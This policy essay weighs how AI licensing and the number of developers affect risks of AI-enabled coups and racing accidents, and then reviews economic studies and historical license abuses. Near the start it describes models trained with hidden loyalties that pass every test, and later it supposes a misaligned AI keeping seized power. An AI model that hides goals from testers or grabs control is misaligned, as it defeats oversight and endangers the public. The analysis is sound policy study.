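People who seize power have always needed other people's help. In August 1991, Communist officials who tried to take over the Soviet government gave up within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson and colleagues think advanced AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

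The most open way for a head of state to seize power with AI is to deploy systems that are loyal to him personally. If military robots and automated government offices follow his orders, lawful or not, he no longer has to persuade people to carry them out.

The loyalty could also be hidden. Someone who controls a model's training could make it behave normally in every test but still help him when he tries to seize power. Once developers rely on AI to build new AI, a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to its successors, and an army might later buy one of them.

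A small group could also keep the strongest models to itself. If AI automates AI research, one developer might pull far ahead, and its leaders would have AI help that nobody else could get. Davidson and colleagues imagine one person with millions of superintelligent systems working on political strategy, propaganda and ways around constitutional safeguards.

Having several developers helps most against exclusive access, because nobody has exclusive use of a capability that rivals also sell. The effect on hidden loyalties is mixed. Rival companies employ people who know how to find a tampered model and have good reason to expose one, but each additional developer is another place where someone could tamper with a model. Having several developers may not help much against a head of state who wants openly loyal systems, since he can buy from whichever company accepts his terms. A company that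 refuses risks losing the business, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. A refusal does at least let the public know what the government asked for.

An army's choice of suppliers may matter more than the number of developers in the country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists political subversion, cyberattacks, backdoors and instructions inserted by insiders as ways to take over an automated military. If every drone and command system runs on the same model, plotters need to corrupt only that model, even if ten other companies make models for civilians.

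Some evidence comes from surveillance systems that governments and police already use. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares several, including China's police data platform in Xinjiang, Moscow's Sfera face-recognition system, and Flock Safety's license-plate cameras in the United States. The Chinese and Russian systems are the most centralized, and the study associates centralization with fewer people who could veto or constrain what the authorities do. But Flock's network is harder to dismantle, because no central authority can switch it all off. None of these systems could carry out a coup, so the comparison supports only the narrower point that centralization removes people who could block a decision.

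### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which Western countries combine all their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in one project. Forethought is a research organization that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Its researchers call the analysis a rough note and say they are less confident in it than in their usual work.

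Some expect a single AI project to concentrate power in several ways. It would have more resources than any of several competitors would. It would face no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to keep up, but a single project could keep its best systems to itself, leaving everyone else with weaker AI. The project would also be closer to the government, because the president has limited attention and can work more closely with one project than with five.

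Careful design could limit some of this. The project might let many companies fine-tune its models and sell access to them, and the law might forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. The researchers doubt that this would be enough. Competing companies sell access because they need the money to survive, but a monopoly would do so only because of a policy, which somebody could reverse. The researchers also haven't seen a convincing explanation of what would make a project obey its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

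A single project would reduce racing among Western companies. Its effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling all the computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and therefore more time to slow down at the dangerous moment. But the merger might add bureaucracy, reduce innovation, and prompt China to merge its own projects or blockade Taiwan. Competition among Western companies also helps safety in some ways, since they examine each other's products and publish safety research to look responsible.

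Security is uncertain for similar reasons. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help guarding them, but it would also be a much more tempting target. The researchers think a single project might protect the model weights better from ordinary thieves than from China, which would try harder than before to steal them.

The researchers' best guess is that a single project would be worse overall than several because it would concentrate power. They hold this view loosely, and it rests partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) is below 10 percent. A reader who puts that chance at 50 percent could accept nearly everything else in the analysis and still favor a single project. The researchers also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger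 than the difference between the two arrangements.

They don't accept that a single project is inevitable. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two companies could split the revenue and each still cover its training costs. To keep the leader from pulling too far ahead, a government could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought also explored a project run jointly by governments, but released most of that work as unfinished research it didn't plan to continue.

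The researchers who fear a monopoly also suggest ways to keep several projects safe. One is a licensing system in which a central body must approve the training of any significantly more capable AI. They would therefore consider putting one authority above all the developers, and whether that is safer than a monopoly depends on what the authority could make the developers do.

### Nationalization

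In ordinary nationalization, the state takes ownership of the developers or runs its own project. In "soft" nationalization, the companies stay private but the state makes their most important decisions. It can gain this control through defense contracts, security rules, officials placed inside the companies, or the threat of refusing a license.

Supporters of state control point out that private companies are developing AI with very little government oversight. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons and space exploration, which governments led from early on, and considers a US project under direct state control. Such a project could put safety ahead of sales, and voters would have at least some influence over the people in charge. But the report warns that a careless or insecure project might harm national security more than leaving things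 as they are. It recommends that a board limit the authority of AI systems that help with the project's research.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments, an arrangement between ownership and regulation. The partnership would buy most of the advanced chips before anyone else could and carry out most of the largest training runs, perhaps eventually all. Private developers could join, build smaller models, or adapt the partnership's models. According to the paper, this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one," but if a training run comes to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, very few organizations will be able to afford one anyway.

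A government would find it easier to take over one company than ten, if only because there would be fewer executives to persuade or replace. But having more companies does little to stop a determined state. In December 1917, President Wilson took control of hundreds of American railroad companies at once. He had legal authority and the country was at war. Under the same conditions, a president probably wouldn't be stopped by having to take over eight AI developers rather than three. The number of developers probably matters more for soft nationalization, which relies on pressure applied in private. If there are ten companies, one can refuse a request and expect some of the others to refuse too, while a single dominant company has to face the government alone.

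Nationalizing AI also leaves open who within the state will control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups", in which whoever operates a superintelligent system uses it to overturn the existing political or military authority. A government that nationalizes AI to keep it from a few executives might therefore lose power to the few officials who run it.

### A model of capture

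A calculation with invented inputs can show why having fewer developers might make a coup easier or harder. Say that plotters "capture" a developer if they secretly get its AI to serve them. Suppose they have a 5 percent chance of capturing each of n developers, and capturing one doesn't change the chance of capturing another.

If capturing a single developer is enough for a coup, and each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of being captured, the risk of a coup with n developers is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 9.8 percent with two developers and 40 percent with ten.

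Now suppose that the other developers' AI can detect and resist a coup, so plotters need a majority. With three developers, they have to capture at least two. The chance of capturing exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or about 0.71 percent, and of capturing all three about 0.01 percent, for a total of about 0.73 percent. With five developers, plotters need at least three, and the risk falls to 0.12 percent.

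A licensing body changes the result if it can command all the licensees, for instance by ordering them to install an update. If plotters have a 2 percent chance of capturing the body, the total risk with five licensees is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1 percent.

| Developers | One is enough | Majority needed | Majority needed, plus a body that commands all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
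| 3 | 14.3% | 0.73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 7 | 30.2% | 0.02% | 2.0% |

Once such a body exists, adding licensees barely lowers the risk, because the risk can't fall below the 2 percent chance that someone captures the body itself. A country that wants to lower the risk further has to make the body harder to capture or give it less power. If the body can refuse permission for a new model but can't change the models already in use, capturing it no longer gives control of every developer, and the last column doesn't apply.

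The effect of licensing depends on how many developers plotters must capture. If they need a majority, and licensing reduces five independent developers to three under a body that can command them, the risk rises from 0.12 to 2.7 percent. If they need only one, and licensing reduces ten developers to three, the risk falls from 40 to about 16 percent, even with the body included.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the developers' risks of capture are independent. AI developers use the same few chip makers and cloud companies, hire from one another, and answer to the same president. If there is a 1 percent chance that some common weakness lets plotters capture all five, the risk of losing a majority rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 percent, and adding more developers barely reduces it. A licensing body that can command the developers is another shared weakness. Dependence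 can also lower the risk, because a failed attempt at one company warns the others, which would make a majority harder to capture than the table shows.

The calculation also treats developers as equally strong. If one of them has more capable AI than all the others together, plotters need only that one, and the risk returns to 5 percent however many small rivals exist. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, such a gap could open if the growth rate keeps rising, because a small early lead then becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same growth path. In that case, forcing the leader to share its older models might do more to prevent a coup than licensing another dozen small companies.

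Finally, the 5 percent risk might depend on the number of developers, since one heavily guarded project could be harder to capture than an ordinary company. But to match five independent developers under the majority assumption, the project would need a risk of 0.12 percent, less than one-fortieth of the 5 percent.

### The race to build AI first

The capture model leaves out accidents, which are the main reason to want fewer developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can speed up by neglecting safety.

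Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

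Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In one version, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each unit of extra chance is worth s × e. Lowering safety also raises the risk of disaster, but the team's own choice causes a disaster only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the expected loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety.

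With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to one fifth and the risk rises to 80 percent. The benefit of reducing safety is the same in both cases, but each of five teams is less likely to be the one whose reduction matters.

The exception is that adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. If μ is 6, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, the same change lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. In this case only the less capable teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are more teams.

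More information generally increases the risk. With two teams, the risk rises from 50 percent to 67 percent when each team knows both teams' capabilities. The leader then decides how many precautions to take based on how far ahead it is, and takes hardly any if the second team is close behind.

The model has no regulator. Suppose a licensing body could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9 in the no-information example. Every team would choose exactly 0.9, and the risk of disaster would be 10 percent whether there were two teams or five. An enforceable standard thus removes the reason for wanting fewer teams, provided the body can measure safety accurately, which is a big assumption.

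The model has a more basic gap for anyone worried about coups. It counts an AI as a success if it works for the team that built it, even if that team wins and then uses it to overthrow the government.

### Newer race models

In most of the more recent models, competition adds danger, though the models differ on when it does. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among firms. With more firms, a larger share goes into speed and a smaller share into safety. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers can help in some cases, but so can the entry of a cautious public developer, even though it increases the number of competitors.

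*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Each lab therefore gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the danger it adds. In the paper's main example, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts.

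The comparison with regulation is more useful than the exact percentages. Removing one of the three labs lowers the risk to 53 percent, while keeping all three under a common limit on research lowers it to 6 percent. If only one lab follows the limit, the risk falls only to 57 percent. A license that limited the pace of research could therefore improve safety much more than one that only reduced the number of labs, at least if foreign rivals didn't take advantage of the slower pace.

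Gan also finds that labs would slow down on their own if they all published their capabilities findings immediately, since no lab could then get ahead. This result gives some unexpected support to Howard's side, but it holds only if publication is complete and instant, and the model does not include foreign competitors.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release potentially unsafe AI prematurely, especially when they use similar technology. But firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience, and then too few enter the market.

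*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment. When the firms are equally advanced and their AI is only a little beyond what is safe, both pause without a government telling them to. If their AI is further beyond what is safe, they race. Gan notes that hidden capabilities make a pause harder to keep up in this model. Secrecy helped in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose once and can't respond to each other later. Because real companies can respond, the newer result is probably the better guide to whether a licensing body should make them report their progress.

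In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's previous choices into account and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. Participants in a simplified game are very different from the board of an AI company, but the result suggests that cutting the number of developers to two wouldn't remove the danger of unsafe development if one of them was behind.

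### When fewer developers are safer

Having fewer developers is safer if one developer can do irreversible damage alone and nobody can enforce a safety standard. With more developers, it's more likely that at least one is captured or careless, and the other companies can't undo the damage done by either.

Having fewer developers increases the risk of a coup if rival developers could otherwise stop one. To do that, rivals would have to be nearly as capable as the leading developer, able to notice that something is wrong, and independent of whoever is attempting the coup. That independence is hard to arrange if the president is the one attempting it.

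Rivals of nearly equal strength are the best protection against a captured developer, but in *Racing to the Precipice* a close rival also leads the front-runner to give up on safety. A clear leader could be careful without being overtaken, but it would also be the only company that plotters needed to capture.

The best theoretical argument for licensing is that an enforceable safety standard is the obvious way to keep several strong rivals without a reckless race. Such a standard works against the concentration of power only if the licensing body can't command the licensees and doesn't use the standard to exclude newcomers. A body that approves each training run on a vague test could do both.

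The risks of accidents and coups also overlap. A reader discussing *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power, and can't easily have people check it in the meantime. If the AI is misaligned, it could keep control for itself. A licensing system that reduced accidents but made coups easier could therefore lose some of its safety gain.

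## Statistical studies of licensing and compliance costs in other industries

Models of coups and AI races take the number of developers as given. Critics say licensing would reduce that number, or at least keep it from growing. Economists have studied how similar rules affected competition in other industries, and have often found that the rules burden small firms most. But in one of the best-measured cases, most of the effect faded within months, and one of the largest reported effects is probably exaggerated.

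### Why established firms might want licensing

In the classic explanation, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new firms. Companies may prefer entry controls to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it.

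Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not let a new airline onto the main routes since 1938. He also reported that federal officials had used their power over deposit insurance to cut the rate of new bank openings by 60 percent. In trucking, he found that the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades while the freight they hauled grew enormously, even though more than 5,000 applications for new licenses arrived each year.

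In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler studied the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across 48 states, limits were stricter where railroads made shorter hauls, which is where trucks threatened them most. But limits were also looser in states with better highways, so a wish to protect the roads probably played some part.

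Stigler's examples show that a licensing body can close an industry to newcomers. They are weaker evidence that established firms are usually responsible for such rules. Industries have often opposed new regulation, which his theory explains poorly (ProMarket retrospective, 2021). The theory better explains what happens once a regulator exists, so AI companies' lobbying for or against a license doesn't show whom it would eventually help.

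Small firms can also benefit from politics, as Stigler recognized. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day and the largest 3.8 percent. Lawmakers who wanted more AI developers could likewise give small ones easier terms.

### How a fixed cost excludes small firms

Licensing can reduce the number of companies even if nobody intends it to, because some compliance costs are about the same for every company. If a license required $20 million of testing, security work and legal advice for each model, it would add 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion program and 40 percent to the cost of a $50 million one.

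If each company expected to earn back its original budget plus 20 percent, the large program would still make a profit of $180 million. The small program would go from a profit of $10 million to a loss of $10 million, and investors probably wouldn't fund it. If officials instead required fewer tests of small programs, so that compliance cost 2 percent of any budget, the small company would pay $1 million and stay profitable.

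A rule can favor large firms and still be good for safety. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), economist Sam Peltzman notes that large drug companies can handle the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can. He also says the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which were meant to make US banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business.

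### Starting a company in 85 countries

*The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) counted the official procedures for starting an ordinary company in 85 countries. Canada required two procedures and the Dominican Republic 21. On average, an entrepreneur had to complete about 10 procedures, wait 47 business days and pay fees equal to 47 percent of a year's income per person.

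If Stigler was right, competition should be weaker where entry is harder. In a survey covering 54 of the countries, businesspeople reported less intense competition where entry required more procedures. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Djankov and colleagues accounted for national income. They also found no evidence that companies were more profitable in countries with heavier entry rules, although they called their profit figures very crude.

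The link with corruption was much stronger. Among countries with similar incomes, those with ten fewer procedures had better corruption scores, by roughly the difference between France and Italy. Countries with more democratic and more limited governments also had fewer procedures. Djankov and colleagues concluded that entry rules mostly benefit the officials who enforce them. Their results therefore support the fear of political capture better than the fear that licensing protects established firms.

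The study compares countries at a single point in time, so it can't show that the procedures caused the corruption. Weak courts, for example, might have led to both. It also leaves out industry-specific requirements, which would include a license for frontier AI, so its findings about registering a company may not apply to showing that a product won't help somebody build a weapon.

### Software companies after Europe's privacy law

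The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is closer to AI licensing because it gave software companies new technical and legal duties. Companies didn't need approval first, but they could be fined up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue for breaking the rules. The law took effect on 25 May 2018, so researchers could compare the market before and after.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which outside vendors supplied more than 27,000 websites with services such as advertising, video hosting and visitor counts during 2018, the year the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. One week after it did, the sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, particularly those owned by Google and Facebook, and the concentration of the vendor market rose by 17 percent.

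By the end of the year both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration had risen by 25 percent in the first week and was still 6.3 percent above its old level in December. Competition therefore recovered in most of the market, but perhaps only because enforcement was weak. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The use of outside vendors had also been growing for years, which could have hidden a lasting effect.

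Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large vendors because they seem better at complying with the law. A license might reduce that advantage. In the public-interest theory that Djankov and colleagues tested, official approval makes an unknown company respectable enough to do business with. A hospital comparing a startup's licensed model with Google's would at least know that both had passed the required tests. Licensing could increase competition in this way, though it would help only startups that could afford the license.

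*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found much larger effects among mobile apps. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and attributed to the GDPR both the disappearance of about a third of the available apps and a 47 percent fall in the rate at which new ones appeared. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly as much, which suggests that many of the missing apps would have been popular. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

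Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google was responsible for much of the disappearance. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten years. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop. This objection is strong enough that the figure of one third shouldn't be used as an estimate of the law's effect.

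Google's cleanup can't fully explain the fall in new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps per quarter also fell by about half in Apple's store. But in both stores the fall began before the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, which is plausible, though something else may have changed in the app business at the same time. Because the law covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever the developer is, there was no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison.

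The law probably also did some good. Apps became less intrusive after it took effect, although part of this improvement continued an earlier trend. An assessment of the law has to include both this gain and the apps that never appeared.

### Approval of medical devices

Medical devices offer a closer parallel to licensing, because a company can't sell a new high-risk device in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that the first company with a new type of device spends 34 percent longer in approval than the companies that follow, a difference of 7.2 months. This implies about 28 months for the first company and 21 for a follower. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had instead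 found an advantage for companies that went first.

The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference in approval times. Knowing what the agency wants seems to matter more. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* describes Stern's analysis of nine devices for which the FDA published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how the agency would judge it. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, after the guidance came out.

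A similar delay in AI might initially reduce concentration, because the first developer to reach a new capability is likely to be one of the richest, and its rivals could catch up while officials worked out how to test it. But a startup would find it harder to afford the wait. If it spends $10 million a month and has nothing to sell, a delay of 7.2 months costs it $72 million, far more than the $20 million of direct compliance costs in the earlier example. Clear tests, published in advance, might help small developers more than a discount on the fee.

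Delay also shortens the time in which a product is valuable. Patent terms run from the date of filing, so a longer approval process leaves a company less time to profit from its patent. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model of this effect, which predicts that adding three years of protection for the riskiest devices would increase development effort aimed at the European market by about 13 percent. The size of that increase depends on the model's assumptions. The problem could be worse for AI, because if rivals overtake a new AI model within a year, a 7.2-month delay takes away 60 percent of its time at the frontier.

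Some of the best evidence that approval rules keep small companies out of a market comes from cases where the government relaxed them. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compares types of medical device that the FDA moved to lighter regulation with types whose rules stayed the same. After the change, companies produced more and better new technology, and the increase was largest among small firms with little experience of regulation. More firms entered the market, and the prices of procedures using the devices fell.

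Since Rogers had a comparison group, his evidence on entry is stronger than the evidence from the GDPR. But the FDA relaxed the rules for established types of device, after it had time to learn their risks. Officials have no such experience with a new frontier model. The study is a good reason to loosen a license requirement once the risks are well understood, but a weaker reason to start without one.

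### Concentration in frontier AI without licensing

Frontier AI would be highly concentrated even without government licensing. Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning one company can serve it more cheaply than several. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but the developer can then sell the same model to millions of customers. A newcomer also needs advanced chips, data and experienced researchers, all of which are scarce.

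The 2025 proposal for a US-led AI partnership counted perhaps four leading projects, and most of the computing power such projects need is in the United States and China.

A license that applied only to developers already spending billions would therefore add little to concentration at first. Compliance costs of $20 million would be 0.4 percent of a $5 billion budget, and a company that can't raise $20 million couldn't train a frontier model anyway. These costs alone probably wouldn't reduce the number of developers, though officials could still do so by refusing licenses.

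Percentages from other industries are of little use for AI because it has so few developers. A 15 percent reduction is meaningful when thousands of websites are choosing among vendors, but 15 percent of four developers is less than one company, so the result would depend on whether a particular developer gave up or a particular official refused it a license. AI customers may also be able to switch to a foreign service or download an open-weight model, which the passengers of a licensed airline could not do. Economists measure concentration by the number of firms, their market shares and their prices, which are poor measures of political or military power, since two companies might divide a market evenly while only one of them supplied the army.

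The cost of a license could matter more as training gets cheaper. If a model with certain capabilities costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost halves every year, training a model with the same capabilities would cost about $31 million in five years. If the law still required a $20 million license for those capabilities, the license would add 64 percent to the cost. Many companies and universities that could by then afford to train the model might be unable to afford the license as well. A requirement that hardly affected competition when Congress passed it would have become a serious barrier to entry.

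A threshold that moved with the frontier would avoid this as long as frontier training stayed expensive, but it would not limit an official's power to refuse a license. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines off the main routes for three decades by refusing their applications, not by charging high application fees.

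## Historical cases of governments using licenses for control

The evidence on how officials use the power to refuse a license is mostly historical. English officials used licenses to censor books, New York politicians used them to reward their party, and US presidents have threatened the licenses of broadcasters that criticized them. The main counterexample is US drug approval, which supporters of AI licensing often cite as a model.

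### The English press before 1695

In 1662, two years after Charles II regained the throne, Parliament made it illegal to print a book without a license. The king pressed for the law. While a committee was considering it, his secretary of state told the House of Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped cause the recent rebellion.

England's Licensing Act of 1662 served both the government and a guild, the Stationers' Company, as Deazley (2008) explains in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*. It let the government read books before publication. From 1663 Roger L'Estrange, the Surveyor of the Press, licensed books outside specialist fields such as law and divinity and led the hunt for unlicensed printing. The Stationers' Company had held a monopoly on most English printing since 1557, according to UWM Libraries' *Expiration of the Licensing Act*. The Act confirmed guild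 members' exclusive rights to the titles they had registered, and in return the guild helped search for illegal presses.

Printers had already presented a commercial request as a security measure in 1660, when a group unhappy that booksellers dominated the guild asked the king for a company of their own and described it as the only way to prevent seditious books. The king did not grant the request. L'Estrange thought the printers and booksellers who were supposed to help him were undermining the system. He was hardly neutral himself, since he controlled the government's newsbook until 1666, according to Gale. Gale adds that the government did not enforce the law strictly.

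The main limit on the system was that the original act lasted only two years, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. It lapsed in 1679, returned in 1685 and ended for good in May 1695, after the Commons refused to renew it and the House of Lords gave way.

The Commons' reasons were mostly commercial. Their case drew on the philosopher John Locke, who had complained to a friend in Parliament that the guild's monopoly on Latin classics produced badly printed books at excessive prices. The Commons mentioned the danger of a new licenser oppressing people, but said more about restraint of trade. They also argued that the law hadn't achieved its purpose and that the courts could punish seditious writers after publication. Locke agreed, and Free Speech History's *1695* quotes a passage in which he wrote that a man should be free to print whatever he would speak, and be answerable for it afterwards.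 He preferred liability to a license for a product whose harms he thought the courts could handle.

Soon after the Licensing Act lapsed, printers set up in towns such as Birmingham and Chester, and newspaper sales grew to 44,000 copies a week, according to Kazan. Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005) notes that the government still tried to control the press by prosecuting seditious libel, including in a case over a pamphlet by Daniel Defoe. Some of the censorship under the Act would therefore have happened without it. But a licenser could block a book by withholding approval, while a prosecutor had to find it after people had started reading it and then win in court.

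### Bank charters as party rewards

In the early United States, a business usually needed a charter, a special act of the state legislature, to become a corporation. In New York, a charter also served as a banking license, because an 1804 law barred unincorporated firms from banking. The legislature granted few bank charters, so each was valuable. In *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York*, Bodenhorn (2006) describes what people did to get one.

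In 1812 the promoters of the Bank of America wanted a charter for a bank six times as large as any in New York City. They were Federalists, so they hired two prominent Republicans to lobby the Republican legislature. The governor suspended the legislature for sixty days over the bribery that followed, but the legislators approved the charter when they returned. Prosecutors put both lobbyists on trial, but the main witnesses, a state senator and the speaker of the Assembly, refused to testify, and the jury acquitted.

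Reformers in New York then tried to make bank charters harder to get. The state constitution of 1821 required a two-thirds vote in both houses, which reformers hoped only deserving banks would win. Critics warned that promoters would only have to persuade more legislators. Whether or not the rule reduced bribery, it made charters scarcer. New York chartered only 12 banks from 1821 to 1828, and none in the last three of those years.

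By 1829, Martin Van Buren's political machine, which opponents called the Albany Regency, controlled New York. A law passed that year made banks pay into a shared fund that insured their customers. This calmed fears about reckless bankers, and the legislature chartered 64 new banks over the next eight years. An early draft of the law would have let anyone open a bank on standard terms, but Van Buren rejected that part because his party would no longer have been able to reward supporters with bank charters.

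Between 1830 and 1837 the Assembly received 535 petitions for bank charters, and 53 charters became law. The usual bribe to a legislator was a promise of free shares in the new bank if its charter passed. The party also decided who could buy shares. More than 500 people applied for stock in the Jefferson County Bank, but a committee with a Regency majority divided all 12,000 shares among 36 men. The party's leaders mostly used the shares to keep their followers loyal rather than to enrich themselves, which strengthened the machine more than ordinary theft would have.

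The system ended after the financial panic of 1837, when voters gave the rival Whig party control of the legislature. The Free Banking Act of 1838 opened banking to anyone who met fixed terms. One term required a bank to back all its notes, the paper money it issued, with collateral. Officials could check this without judging the banker. By 1860 about eighteen states had passed similar laws.

Bodenhorn credits the change with removing a source of corruption, arguing that administrators who apply rules are harder to corrupt than legislators with discretion. The effect on the number of banks is less clear. The share of New York counties without a bank fell from 66 percent in 1830 to 5 percent in 1857, but it had already reached 27 percent before the new law. Losses from failed free banks were substantial in the 1840s and fell only in the 1850s. New York was able to recover from a few bank failures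 and learn from them, but supporters of AI licensing would say that the first bad failure of a frontier model might be much worse.

### Broadcast licenses

US television stations need a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) because only so many can broadcast in one place without interfering with each other. They must also operate in the "public interest," a term the commissioners have broad discretion to interpret.

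In September 1972, President Richard Nixon said privately that the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate break-in, would have trouble renewing its television licenses. Within months, groups that included some of his supporters applied to take over the licenses of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both licenses after a long and expensive defense.

The FCC's recent dispute with ABC, which Disney owns, has gone further. In September 2025, after the comedian Jimmy Kimmel commented on the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency could act "the easy way or the hard way." Disney suspended Kimmel's show for six days. The following April, Kimmel joked about the president's wife, and on 27 April President Trump called for ABC to fire him. The next day the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for renewal within 30 days, as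 KIOS's *FCC orders early license renewal for ABC stations* (2026) reports, although their licenses had at least two years left.

Calling in a license early shifts the burden of proof to its holder. Carr told reporters that Disney would have to show that its stations had served the public interest, and that anyone could petition the FCC to refuse renewal, according to Fox News' *FCC boss Brendan Carr maintains early ABC license renewal is about DEI*. A license that runs until 2028 gives its holder little security if an official can reopen it at any time.

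Carr says the order had nothing to do with Kimmel. He says the FCC was investigating whether Disney's diversity policies discriminated against some employees, and that Disney had been slow to hand over documents. FCC rules allow an early renewal when an investigation needs one. But an ABC station said in its filing, quoted in Bleeding Cool's *Disney/ABC Files TV Station Renewals "Under Protest"; Calls Out FCC*, that the agency hadn't demanded an early renewal in over five decades and had never before demanded them from a network's stations all at once.

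Disney sued in August, and on 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review while the case continues. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Prosecutor Praises ABC for Choosing To 'Fight Back'* (2026), she wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders" and counted 11 times in two years that Trump had publicly called for ABC to lose its licenses. She found that ABC will probably win, but she has not issued a final judgment, and Carr has said the FCC will appeal.

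The FCC hasn't taken away any of ABC's licenses, but the threat seems to have had an effect. ABC told the court that, amid concern about the regulator, it had changed its booking of political guests on *The View* and its presidential coverage. It also put a candidate's interview with Kimmel on YouTube instead of television. ABC had a reason to emphasize such changes in a lawsuit, but a count of revoked licenses would miss this kind of harm.

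The court's protection was partial and slow, with the injunction coming almost seven months after the order. A television station can stay on the air during a lawsuit, but an unapproved AI model would be falling behind its rivals. Hindustan Times' *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC station licenses* reports that AliKhan also declined to forbid future informal threats, because ABC hadn't specified what they might be. Carr has since said the FCC is acting against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts," according to TV Tech's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*.

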